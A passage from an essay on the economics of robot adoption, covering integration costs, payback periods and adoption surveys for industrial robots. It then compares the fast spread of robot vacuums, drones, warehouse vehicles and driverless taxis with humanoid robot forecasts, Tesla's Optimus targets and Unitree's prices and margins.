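Each cut in the arm's price also makes the next one less useful. If the arm starts as a third of the total cost and gets 65 percent cheaper, it makes up 15 percent of the new total. A second 65 percent cut would lower that total by less than 10 percent.

Because the arm is only a third of an installation's cost, the loop between falling prices and rising sales is weaker. If arms get 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production and the other costs stay the same, a doubling makes an installation less than 7 percent cheaper. For falling prices alone to sustain steady growth, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 10, compared with about 3 if the arm were the whole cost.

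### BCG's spot welder

The Boston Consulting Group's 2015 study, which forecast robot numbers fairly accurately, tracked the cost of a complete system. PlasticsToday (2015) reports that the average cost of an advanced robotic spot welder fell from $182,000 in 2005 to $133,000 in 2014. BCG expected the cost to fall another 22 percent by 2025, to about $104,000.

The $133,000 figure makes more sense as the cost of buying the welder and getting it into service than as the total cost of owning and operating it, which is how PlasticsToday describes it. BCG also estimated that a spot-welding robot cost about $8 an hour to use. At that rate, $133,000 would pay for less than two years of round-the-clock work, while the carmaker in Sanneman and colleagues' interviews expected its robots to run almost continuously for at least seven years. The figure must therefore leave out most of the operating costs.

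The system's cost fell by 3.4 percent a year from 2005 to 2014, and BCG's forecast implied a fall of 2.2 percent a year after that. At 2.2 percent a year, the cost would take about 30 years to halve. If BCG did not adjust its figures for inflation, the cost fell by about 40 percent in real terms from 2005 to 2014, rather than 27 percent.

The arm may account for most of that decline. Suppose it made up a third of the 2005 cost, or about $61,000, and its price halved by 2014, as ARK's analyst Sam Korus found for robots in general over a decade. That would account for $30,000 of the $49,000 saving. The cost of everything else would have fallen from about $121,000 to $103,000, or less than 2 percent a year. Spot welding is also a favourable case, because car plants use many similar robots to make the same joints for years.

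BCG nevertheless thought robots were already much cheaper than workers in some industries. It compared $8 an hour for the robot welder with $25 for a worker. For an assembly task in US electronics factories, it put a small Universal Robots arm at about $4 an hour and a worker at $24. BCG estimated that manufacturers start to invest heavily once a robot is 15 percent cheaper than a worker. By that estimate, US electronics factories should already have been investing heavily in robots.

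A robot's hourly cost depends on how many hours of useful work it gets. A $120,000 installation that lasts five years costs $4 an hour if it runs 6,000 hours a year, before maintenance and power. At 2,000 hours a year it costs $12 an hour, and at 500 hours it costs $48. A factory with long runs of one product can easily fill 6,000 hours, but a small workshop may have only a few hundred hours a year of work that suits the robot.

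### Payback at a small factory

In an invented but plausible example, a small manufacturer wants a robot to load parts into a press. The arm costs $40,000 and everything else costs $80,000. A worker costs $30 an hour and loads one part a minute, so loading by hand costs 50 cents a part.

If the robot works at the same speed for one shift, or 2,000 hours a year, it replaces $60,000 of labour. Maintenance costs $6,000, and paying someone to supply and check the robot for a tenth of the shift costs another $6,000. The factory saves $48,000 a year and recovers its investment in two and a half years.

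The table changes one assumption at a time and then combines the changes. When the robot stops, the factory loses output and has to pay someone to clear the fault. A changeover to a new product takes the robot out of use for an eight-hour day and costs $1,000 in outside help.

| Case | Installed cost | Yearly saving | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $120,000 | $48,000 | 2.5 years |
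| Arm 65% cheaper | $94,000 | $48,000 | 2.0 years |
| Free arm | $80,000 | $48,000 | 1.7 years |
| Robot takes 75 seconds per part | $120,000 | $36,000 | 3.3 years |
| One six-minute stoppage every hour | $120,000 | $36,000 | 3.3 years |
| One changeover a month | $120,000 | $33,100 | 3.6 years |
| Slower robot, stoppages and changeovers | $120,000 | $11,400 | 10.5 years |
| The same, with a free arm | $80,000 | $11,400 | 7.0 years |
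| Starting assumptions, two shifts | $120,000 | $96,000 | 1.3 years |

The arm is a one-time expense, but slow cycles and stoppages cost the factory money every hour. Each of the three problems lengthens the payback period by at least about as much as a free arm would shorten it. Together they make the robot a poor investment even if the arm costs nothing. Adding a second shift shortens the payback period more than a free arm would, which favours large plants that run day and night.

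Companies that buy robots report quick paybacks. ITIF's *A Time to Act* (2025), from a Washington think tank that wants a national robotics strategy, quotes payback periods of 1.2 to 2 years for companies with 150 to 200 people and 2 to 5 years for somewhat larger ones. These companies presumably bought robots because they had suitable work, so their experience may not apply to firms that considered a robot and decided against it. ITIF thinks that costs still need to fall and that robots need to be easier to use and more flexible.

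### Why integration gets cheaper slowly

The cost of the airplanes in Wright's experience curve fell as workers built the same model in the same plant, but an integrator's hundredth installation may be the first of its kind. *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024) describes a project in which the site changed between the system's design and its installation, leaving a pole in the robot's path. Integration can take several months, so such changes happen occasionally. A redesign then adds to the cost, and knowing about the pole doesn't help the integrator at the next factory.

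Integration also requires skilled people, and some companies told Sanneman and colleagues that there weren't enough integrators to meet demand. Making more robots doesn't lower engineers' hourly pay, which tends to rise with the wages that a robot is supposed to save. Integration can therefore get cheaper only if each job takes fewer hours.

Some firms have reduced those hours. The electronics manufacturer with the Plexiglass screens considered its dependence on integrators a liability and began doing the work itself. It was slow at first and made several mistakes, but it judged the long-term benefit worthwhile. It was also standardising its workcell equipment so that its plants around the world could share solutions. A company with many plants can move down its own experience curve this way, but a workshop with one robot can't, and it has no access to what the large company learned.

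Robot makers have had a commercial reason to keep their software interfaces different. One explained that hardware is now much the same across brands, so the software interface distinguishes them. Another said that suppliers do not want to standardise. Little of the hardware follows a common standard either, apart from the flange, the plate to which the gripper attaches. Design complexity is also high, meaning that a change to one part affects many others. For example, a new gripper can require a new workcell.

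### Who has robots, and what stops the rest

The best evidence on adoption comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey. Acemoglu and colleagues analysed a round covering 2016 to 2018, which sampled over 300,000 firms, and found that 2 percent of US firms used robots, while 40 percent used specialised software. Among manufacturers, 8.7 percent used robots, but these were mostly large companies and employed 45 percent of manufacturing workers.

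In the same survey, half of the firms without robots said the technology was not applicable to their business, and 41 percent reported no obstacle to adopting it. Only 7 percent said robots were too expensive, and 1 percent lacked access to capital. Among firms that did use robots, 17 percent complained about the expense, perhaps because they knew the full cost.

Taken literally, these answers mean that most firms have no work for a robot and that cost hardly matters. A law office surely has no such work, but this is less obvious for factories, and 55 percent of manufacturers gave the same answer in the 2023 round, according to *The Robots Nobody Bought*, a newsletter essay on the results. The essay argues that "not applicable" covers two groups: firms whose work today's robots can't do, and firms that looked at what it would take to fit a robot into their building and dropped the idea.

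It supports this argument by comparing firms of different sizes. The last two rows of the table leave out firms that considered the technology inapplicable:

| | Firms with 1–4 employees | Firms with 25,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Use robots | 0.8% | 21.5% |
| Use robots, among firms to which they apply | 19% | 79% |
| Use specialised software, among firms to which it applies | 78% | 92% |

Small firms generally have the software they want, but most of those that could use a robot don't have one. A fixed integration cost would produce this pattern, because a large firm can spread it over more output. But a large firm also has more tasks, so it is more likely to have at least one that suits a robot, even if integration is cheap. The figures for the largest firms also come from small samples.

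A separate count of factories found a similar gap, with robots at 1.6 percent of the smallest plants and 41 percent of those with a thousand workers or more. The overall figure was 6.4 percent, although the U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing Industrial Robotic Equipment* counted any plant that had bought a robot or spent money on robotic equipment that year.

BCG had expected small firms to catch up. Michael Zinser, a BCG partner, said in 2015 that the business case would be compelling in most industries within five to ten years, "even for many small and midsized manufacturers". Seven years later, there was no sign of this in the United States. NCSES's *Use of robotics as a production technology for goods and services*, a federal table for 2016 to 2018, shows that 1.8 percent of all firms and 1.2 percent of the smallest firms used robots, with firms that didn't know included in the totals.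 In the 2023 round, the figures were 1.3 and 0.8 percent, though changes to the survey may explain the drop.

Canada's results are similar, even though its survey defines robotics differently, including robots with image recognition and automated guided vehicles. Chatti, Di Marco and Li (2024), in *Robotics Technologies Adoption*, found that 2.0 percent of enterprises and 8.4 percent of manufacturers had adopted robotics by 2022. Almost 95 percent of enterprises called robotics irrelevant to their business.

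Chatti and colleagues also list the obstacles that adopters rated as significant. Trouble recruiting qualified staff came first, at 25 percent, followed by a low return or long payback period, at 21 percent. About 20 percent had difficulty fitting the technology into their existing systems, and 13.5 percent cited disruption to production. The list has no separate entry for the robot's price, so we can't compare price with the other obstacles, but the responses do confirm that even firms that go ahead have trouble with the work surrounding the robot.

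### The case that software will cut the cost

Optimists can reasonably reply that if integration is the expensive part, better software could make it cheaper, and software does spread like computing. At BCG, Küpper, Lorenz and colleagues argue that advanced robots allow faster setup, commissioning and reconfiguration, and that these robots will get cheaper as software takes over functions from hardware. A robot that can see where a part is lying needs fewer fixtures. According to ARK's 2016 article, learned control could teach a robot a task in about eight hours, while a human programmer would need days.

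The electronics manufacturer's experience supports part of this. It had come to prefer collaborative arms because its engineers could stand beside them and test ideas quickly, without worrying about collisions. The arms saved engineering time even though they ended up behind screens.

Robot makers have also become more open since Sanneman and colleagues' interviews. The IFR (2025) reports that they are now designing products around open interfaces and industry standards. Fanuc's next controller, for example, will work with ROS2, the successor to Willow Garage's Robot Operating System, and run programs written in Python, a widely used language. Integrators could then reuse more of the code they write for one brand of robot on another.

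Programming, like the arm, is only one part of the cost of automation. If setup is a third of the lifetime cost, as ABB estimated, and programming is a quarter of setup, making programming five times faster would lower the total by less than 7 percent. A larger saving would require software that also shortens commissioning, handles misplaced parts and recovers from its own errors.

The carmaker in the interviews had tried some of the easy-to-program systems, but they did not speed up integration because their arms were not robust enough for its production lines. It also considered the original ROS not robust enough, though it had hopes for ROS2. *BANSAI* notes that recent surveys of industrial programming methods don't mention AI-based ones, despite years of research.

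ARK expected robot shipments to grow 10- to 100-fold as these methods spread, but gave no date. Factories bought about 250,000 industrial robots in 2015 and a little over 600,000 in 2025. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of research on AI models for factory robots, still lists high system cost and a lack of common integration guidelines as barriers to wider use. The American and Canadian adoption figures stop at 2022, before most of the newer software reached the market, so they can't show whether small factories have begun to benefit from it.

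## Robots that did spread quickly

Consumers bought almost 34.2 million robots in 2025, 37 percent more than the year before, according to *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), an IFR release reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz. That is more than fifty times the number of industrial robots that factories installed. Most of the consumer robots clean floors. Small drones and warehouse vehicles have also spread quickly. Driverless taxis have too, though they took much longer to arrive than forecasters expected.

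### Robot vacuum cleaners

In the early 1980s Joe Jones, a young researcher at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, told his friends that robots would be doing all sorts of jobs within three to five years. The first household robot to sell in large numbers, iRobot's Roomba, didn't arrive until 2002, and Jones was one of its two inventors. *Don't Fear the Robot* (Jones, 2020) explains how the Roomba came to be so simple.

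The Roomba cost $200, while a robot vacuum that the Swedish company Electrolux had released a year earlier cost about $1,500. iRobot's co-founder Helen Greiner put the Roomba's parts and assembly at under $100 in her slides *Disruptive Products* (Greiner, 2020). A system for measuring the robot's position would have added more than $1,000, so Jones's team left it out. The robot drove forward until its bumper hit something, turned until the way was clear, and drove on. An ordinary vacuum cleaner draws about 1,400 watts, which would have emptied the battery in about a minute, so the team used a rotating brush like the one in a Victorian carpet sweeper. They added a 3-watt vacuum after people in a focus group heard that the robot had none and halved the price they would pay.

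A robot vacuum can wander at random because a missed patch of floor does no harm. If each run misses a random 20 percent of the floor, less than 1 percent is still uncleaned after three runs, and running the robot every day costs the owner almost nothing. A welding robot that missed 20 percent of its joints would be useless.

One standard product could work in millions of homes because floors are flat and the robot doesn't need to pick up anything except dirt. The Roomba's round body let it spin in place to get out of a corner, whatever the furniture looked like. This still took a lot of engineering. In IEEE Spectrum's *Roomba Inventor Joe Jones on His New Weed-Killing Robot*, Jones said the program grew from about half a dozen behaviours to more than 50 as the team dealt with awkward cases, such as meeting a wall while backing away from a staircase. But iRobot did that work once and copied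 it into every unit. Owners did the remaining integration for free by moving cables and socks out of the way.

iRobot had sold 1.5 million Roombas by the time of MIT Technology Review's *Will Home Robots Ever Clean Up?*, when the range cost $150 to $300. The publisher of a later book by Jones puts total sales at nearly 50 million. Prices did not keep falling, though. A new top model cost $699.99 in 2013, as Kerr (2013) reported. Figures from the market research firm IDC, in a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *로보락, 글로벌 로봇청소기 1위…점유율 23.7%*, show that makers shipped 7.885 million robot vacuums worth $3.89 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That comes to about $493 each, 7.9 percent more than a year earlier. Even after inflation, the average robot vacuum now costs about a third more than the first Roomba did.

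The low price in 2002 opened the market, and after that makers mostly used cheaper components to build better robots. In 2010 Neato sold a vacuum with a small laser scanner for $399, so the position sensing that Jones couldn't afford had become a standard part within a decade. Current models recognise obstacles and empty themselves into a dock. The quality-adjusted price has surely fallen a long way, as it did for personal computers, and buyers responded. The robots also did the work people bought them for, unlike Jibo and Kuri.

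### Why iRobot failed

At its peak, iRobot had more than 80 percent of the world market for robot vacuums, according to Jiemian's *iRobot files for Chapter 11 as Chinese contract manufacturer takes control*. Its revenue fell from nearly $1.6 billion in 2021 to about $682 million in 2024, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. The market kept growing as iRobot declined. IDC's *The Rise of Chinese Smart Vacuum Giants* (2025) counts 17.42 million robot vacuums shipped in the first three quarters of 2025, up 18.7 percent.

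Colin Angle, who co-founded iRobot and ran it for years, mainly blames Chinese competitors with a protected home market. *'It's a cage match'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he told a podcast iRobot had briefly led in China before the government favoured local companies. He also blames the regulators who opposed Amazon's planned $1.7 billion purchase of iRobot, a deal the two companies abandoned in January 2024. IDC puts more weight on iRobot's own decisions. The company stayed with camera navigation after its rivals had adopted lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and works better in poor light, and it kept its prices high while rivals sold better-equipped robots for less. Its first combined vacuum and mop came out in 2022, more than five years after its competitors'.

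Angle's explanation works for China but less well for Europe, where the same Chinese brands took customers without a protected market. iRobot's finances made recovery harder. According to court filings cited in Cyprus Mail's *Roomba maker iRobot files for bankruptcy protection in the US* (2025), iRobot owed $190 million from a 2023 loan, taken out while the Amazon deal was stalled, and US tariffs added $23 million to its costs in 2025. Under the bankruptcy plan, iRobot's main manufacturer, the Chinese company Picea, cancelled the debt and took all the shares.

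Cheap standard components probably hurt iRobot as much as they helped robot vacuums. Once any manufacturer could buy a good laser scanner, iRobot's clever way of cleaning without one was no longer worth much. Investors who correctly forecast in 2002 that robot vacuums would spread could still have lost their money by holding iRobot shares to the end.

### Small drones

The typical small drone is a quadcopter, which has four propellers, each attached directly to its own motor. It climbs, tilts and turns by changing the speed of each motor, so it needs none of the complicated linkages in a helicopter's rotor. But it is unstable, so a processor has to read motion sensors and correct the motors hundreds of times a second to keep it from tumbling.

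Sensors good enough to keep a small drone steady in flight used to be aerospace equipment. Then phone makers began putting tiny gyroscopes and accelerometers into handsets, to rotate the screen and steady the camera, and ordered them by the hundred million. They also ordered satellite positioning chips, small cameras and radios in similar quantities, and drone makers could buy all of these parts off the shelf. Chris Anderson, who left the editorship of *Wired* to run the drone maker 3D Robotics, said drones had benefited from the competition among smartphone makers.

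Drones did get cheaper as output grew, but most of the relevant output was phones. An experience curve fitted to the few thousand drones that hobbyists had built by 2010 would have badly underestimated how far prices would fall. The Chinese company DJI launched its Phantom drone in January 2013 at $679 without a camera, and its 2024 Neo cost $199 with one. The US government's drone register passed a million entries in January 2018.

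Like Rethink Robotics, DJI relied on software to make up for cheap hardware. This worked for drones because a flying camera can drift ten centimetres and still take a good picture. A camera drone in open air also has little to run into and nothing to grip. As with vacuums, the product's success didn't protect the early companies. 3D Robotics stopped making consumer drones in 2016, after DJI cut its prices.

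Delivery drones used similar motors and sensors but spread far more slowly. In December 2013 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said that drones might be delivering packages in four or five years. Amazon began regular deliveries in the United States at the end of 2022, in two towns. A delivery drone has to fly out of its operator's sight, over people and property, and put a load down safely in an unfamiliar yard. Aviation regulators wanted evidence that drones could do this, which cheaper gyroscopes didn't provide.

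### Warehouse vehicles

Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, in 2012. A Kiva robot drives under a free-standing shelf, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who takes out the ordered item. This saves the worker from walking the aisles. The worker still works out how to grip a book or a bottle of shampoo, so the robot avoids the problem that most household robots failed to solve.

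Warehouses had to change to suit Kiva's robots. Kiva's engineers divided the storage floor into a grid and stuck a printed code on each square, so a robot could find its position with a cheap downward-facing camera. They kept people out of the area, so the robots didn't have to recognise and avoid them. The shelves all had the same underside, so the robots could handle every load the same way, whatever it contained. Central software planned the routes. Running these robots among ordinary aisles and forklifts would have required much better sensors and software.

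This redesign is an expensive form of system integration, but Amazon could reuse it from site to site, which integrators can rarely do. Its next-generation vehicle, Hercules, lifts about 567 kilograms, stands about 20 centimetres high instead of 30, and has half as many parts. Amazon put it into six European warehouses within three months in 2017, according to *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅.

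Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025, when it had about 1.56 million employees (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It operates more than 300 facilities (Quartz, *Amazon now has 1 million robots*). Amazon has a fifth as many robots as all the world's factories, although a vehicle that carries shelves is much simpler than a welding arm.

Amazon's robot arms are a useful comparison because they have the same owner, the same buildings and ample funding. Scott Dresser, Amazon's robotics chief, said in October 2026 that most of the million robots move things around and only a few thousand are arms that pick up goods or packages. 虎嗅 also reports results for Vulcan, an arm that takes items from crowded shelves. Between January and March 2025, it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9 percent. The software passed another 19.4 percent of requests to a person because it could not find a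 workable plan. Vulcan therefore completed at most about 73 percent of its assigned picks, and when it failed, a vehicle often had to carry the whole shelf to a human workstation.

*Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025), published on Amazon's site, presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms at once. Four months later, Amazon added a note saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep the underlying technology. The company still expects to more than double its number of arms in 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

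Amazon's fleet grew because the robots did useful work for enough hours a day to pay for the redesign. Price had little to do with it, since the company builds the robots for itself. Smaller companies have to buy or rent them. The International Federation of Robotics counted almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, up 24 percent. These are robots for commercial work outside manufacturing, and about 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics. In the United States, most customers for logistics robots now pay for them as a service, which leaves the supplier with more of the risk that a robot will sit idle.

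The IFR's 2025 total for logistics robots was 21 percent higher than the year before, which implies about 97,000 in 2024, but its previous edition gave 102,900. The figures come from a sample of suppliers that changes every year (238 in the latest edition), so the IFR strongly advises against comparing editions. It also does not scale the figures up to the whole industry, so the true number of robots sold is presumably higher. The growth could be somewhat faster or slower than 21 percent.

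### Driverless taxis

In August 2016 Ford said it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride-hailing service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. He expected rides to become cheaper and more convenient than owning a car. In 2021 Waymo, a sister company of Google, ran the only driverless taxi service open to the American public, in the suburbs of Phoenix.

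Lidar was the part that seemed to make driverless cars too expensive, and its price fell about as fast as any optimist could have hoped:

| Year | Price of one lidar sensor | Driverless taxi service in the US |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | $75,000 | None, though Google was testing cars with a person at the wheel |
| 2017 | about $7,500 (Waymo's own design) | Waymo began tests with nobody at the wheel |
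| 2020 | several thousand dollars or less | Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix |
| 2025 | under $200 (a mass-market sensor from the Chinese company Hesai) | Waymo passed 250,000 paid rides a week |

The sensors are not equivalent, since Hesai's cheap model is for driver assistance in ordinary cars and a driverless taxi carries several more capable ones. But by a rough calculation, lidar had stopped being the main obstacle by 2017. A taxi that makes 20 trips a day for five years makes about 35,000 trips. A $75,000 sensor adds a little over $2 per trip, and a $7,500 sensor adds 21 cents. A safety driver who earns $25 an hour and supervises two trips an hour adds $12.50 per trip. The large saving comes only from removing the driver, which requires reliable software.

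Proving that self-driving cars were reliable took a long time because serious crashes are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers, who cause about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years. Companies can learn sooner from minor collisions, which are more common, but they still need a large fleet on the road to collect evidence of safety, and regulators are reluctant to allow a large fleet without that evidence.

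A single bad crash could also undo years of progress. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Waymo had received permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour only two months before the crash.

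With permission and a good safety record, Waymo grew quickly. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in the spring of 2024 and about 250,000 a year later. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 rides in California alone in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50 percent more than in September 2025. In August, the state regulator had approved an expansion to 18 counties.

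Waymo's service covers 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) or, by another count, 13 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). In October, Waymo announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now book a ride (*From the road*, 2026). Later that month, it added nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Even so, the forecasts of 2016 were far too high, since most Americans get around in their own cars.

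This growth came from riders who paid extra for a service that finally worked. In 2025 the price-comparison app Obi found that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost an average of about $20, compared with less than $16 for Uber. The growth also came before Waymo had many cheaper vehicles. Its new van, the Ojai, should cost less than its modified Jaguars, but only about 300 were in service in August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026).

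Robot taxis took longer to spread than robot vacuums largely because driving is much less forgiving than vacuuming. Waymo has made the job more forgiving where it can. A car that can't work out what to do may stop and get help from a remote worker, which happened about four times per 100 rides in California in the third quarter of 2026. The company also chooses where its cars drive, opening one area at a time, and in 2026 it kept them off freeways for more than two months. Passengers load their own bags, so the cars don't have to handle objects.

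Expansion has costs beyond the price of the vehicles. Hubbard found that 47.9 percent of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1 percent in the second. If each mile costs the same to drive, that change alone raised the cost of a passenger mile by about 13 percent in three months. The fleet may have grown faster than demand, or Waymo may have been preparing cars for new areas, in which case the empty share should fall again once those areas open.

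## Humanoid robots, 2021 to 2026

Robot vacuums, camera drones and driverless taxis each do one job, but makers of humanoid robots hope to sell one machine that can do thousands, in factories and homes that already suit the human body. If such a machine worked, buyers would need much less system integration, and a single design could reach the production volumes that made computers cheap.

The current wave of humanoid robots began in August 2021, when Elon Musk announced that Tesla would build one, later named Optimus. Since then, one leading maker's prices have fallen about as fast as the cost of computing once did, and sales have beaten at least one forecast. But few of the robots do work that someone would otherwise pay a person to do.

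### The forecasts

In November 2022, Goldman Sachs expected the market for humanoid robots to reach at least $6 billion in 10 to 15 years, or $154 billion by 2035 if every obstacle disappeared (Electrek, 2022). Fourteen months later, the bank's *Humanoid Robot* (Du and Isayama, 2024) raised the main forecast to $38 billion and 1.4 million robots a year by 2035.

Du and Isayama used an explicit cost curve. They estimated that the cost of making an advanced humanoid had fallen 40 percent in a year, from about $250,000 to $150,000, when they had expected a fall of 15 to 20 percent. They then plotted falling cost against the value of a robot's output, assuming that a robot is twice as efficient as a human worker, and estimated that robots would pay for themselves between 2024 and 2027 in factories and between 2028 and 2031 for consumers. Cost was only part of their case, since they also wrote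 that progress in AI had surprised them most.

ARK Invest relied on Wright's law, as it had for industrial robots. Its *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) predicts that as costs decline, general-purpose robots will bring in more than $24 trillion a year "at scale", but gives no date. Korus (2024), in *How ARK Is Thinking About Humanoid Robotics*, splits this about equally between homes and manufacturing. He also calculates that robots replacing every factory worker in the United States would earn their suppliers about $390 billion a year, if the suppliers kept half the wages saved. The US has roughly a sixth of world manufacturing, so the same calculation for the whole world would give about $2.3 trillion. Most of ARK's $12 trillion for manufacturing must therefore come from elsewhere, presumably from factories producing far more than they do now.

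Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts a $5 trillion market and about a billion robots by 2050. The bank expects the cost of a humanoid in rich countries to fall from around $200,000 in 2024 to $150,000 by 2028 and $50,000 by 2050 as production grows, but says adoption will also depend on better technology, regulation and public acceptance. A year later it put the 2050 market at $7.5 trillion, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026).

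The research firm IDTechEx expects the average price of a humanoid robot to fall from $114,700 in 2024 to about $37,000 in 2030, or 17 percent a year, but it doesn't treat this forecast as a guarantee of demand. Humanoid.guide's *IDTechEx forecasts humanoid robot costs will fall sharply by 2030* reports that the firm warns returns to buyers won't change in step with prices. IDTechEx's *Humanoid Robots 2026-2036* puts the market at a fairly modest $29.5 billion in 2036.

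Forecasts for 2035 differ widely. Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035* (2026) reports Interact Analysis's forecast of $15 billion and over 700,000 robots a year, while *Humanoid robots*, by the German consultancy Roland Berger, gives $300 billion as a baseline and $750 billion as an optimistic case. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted 38,000 shipments in 2030, but the industry shipped more than that in the first nine months of 2026.

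| Forecaster | Forecast | Explicit cost curve? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Isayama | $38 billion in 2035 | Yes, along with AI progress | Not due |
| Du and Isayama | Factory robots pay for themselves from some point in 2024–2027 | Yes | Open until the end of 2027 |
| ARK Invest | Over $24 trillion a year | Yes, Wright's law | No date |
| Morgan Stanley | $5 trillion by 2050 | Partly | Not due |
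| IDTechEx | Average price of $37,000 in 2030 | Yes | Not due |
| Robotics 24/7 (Interact Analysis) | $15 billion in 2035 | Not stated | Not due |
| Roland Berger | $300 to $750 billion in 2035 | Partly | Not due |
| Omdia | 38,000 shipments in 2030 | Not stated | Passed in 2026 |

### Tesla's targets

Tesla's forecasts are about production, and several have come due. In September 2022 Musk said Optimus would probably cost less than $20,000. Dated targets followed:

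| Date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Possible sales to other companies by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| June 2024 | More than 1,000 robots working at Tesla in 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025 | Missed |
| March 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026 | Missed |
| September 2026 | 20,000 robots a week eventually | Not due |
| October 2026 | 1,000 robots a week | Not due |
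| October 2026 | Deliveries to customers in late 2027 | Not due |

Outside estimates of Tesla's Optimus robot shipments in 2025 range from about 150 to under 1,000. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Tesla was not yet using Optimus in its factories in any material way. Tesla then closed a car line in Fremont, California, to make room for a robot line with a planned capacity of a million robots a year.

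The hands are a large part of the problem, as *Elon Musk Wants To Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week* (Tiarsmith, 2026) explains. A useful hand needs many small joints that are strong, sensitive and able to survive constant gripping, but it has little room for motors. Tesla's recent design puts the motors in the forearm, where they pull on tendons. On October 7, *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (Schurman, 2026) reported the lower target of 1,000 robots a week. Two weeks later, Tesla said production had begun but gave no target, according to *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (EconoTimes, 2026).

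*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla blamed the robot's hands, durability and AI for the delay, and that Boston Dynamics and the Chinese carmaker XPeng face the same difficulties. Musk said in December that Optimus could reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (EconoTimes, 2026).

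Tesla's robot wasn't good enough to do the factory work Tesla had for it. Tesla planned to be its own first customer and had plenty of that work, so weak demand can't explain these delays.

### Prices and what lies behind them

Chinese makers have cut prices much faster than most forecasters expected. In early 2025 the G1, from the Hangzhou company Unitree, cost $16,000 with three-fingered hands and $21,000 with five-fingered ones, while EngineAI's PM01 cost $13,700, according to *Humanoid Robot Price Break*. That July Unitree announced the R1 at $5,900. In October the Beijing start-up Noetix offered Bumi, a 94-centimetre robot for education and play, for 9,998 yuan (about $1,400).

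Du and Isayama's forecast for 2035 implies revenue of about $27,000 per robot. Unitree's average price was already below that in 2025. But its G1 is only about 1.3 metres tall and its arms can lift just a few kilograms, so it is not a cheaper version of the machine that Morgan Stanley priced at $200,000. Robotics & Automation News reports that most commercial humanoids cost between $20,000 and $120,000, and that advanced industrial ones can cost more than $250,000.

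Unitree's average price is the usual evidence of a cost curve. Hernández Dalas (2026), in *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business*, gives a fall from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in the first nine months of 2025. That is nearly half a year, about as fast as the cost of computation fell after 1980. Unitree's accounts also show what the robots cost to make:

| | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
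|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids sold | 5 | 410 | 3,551 |
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,700 | 167,600 |
| Average cost to make (yuan) | 73,200 | 82,300 | 62,200 |
| Gross margin | 88% | 68% | 63% |

The price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72 percent, but the cost of making one fell by only 15 percent. In 2023 the company could charge eight times what a robot cost to make because hardly anyone else sold one. Most of the price drop since then has come from a thinner margin on humanoids, so it can't continue for long. Hernández Dalas takes the rise in Unitree's overall gross margin to about 60 percent as an encouraging sign, but the margin on humanoids fell.

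From 2024 to 2025, Unitree's cost per humanoid fell by 24 percent while the total number it had made rose from 554 to 4,255, almost three doublings. That gives a learning rate of about 9 percent per doubling. But the humanoids share parts with Unitree's robot dogs, and if the count includes the dogs made since 2022, the rate is about 17 percent, close to the typical 20 percent. Even the 17 percent figure may be too high, because part of the saving came from selling a smaller model. Unitree's learning rate is ordinary, and well below the 50 percent ARK once assumed for industrial robots.

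Further cost cuts are likely but will depend on particular parts. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) puts the components of an entry-level humanoid at $8,000 to $10,000, which is close to Unitree's cost. Stronger robots may need planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a powerful push. Du and Isayama found that each screw took an hour or more to make, on precision grinding machines that were in short supply.

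### How many have shipped

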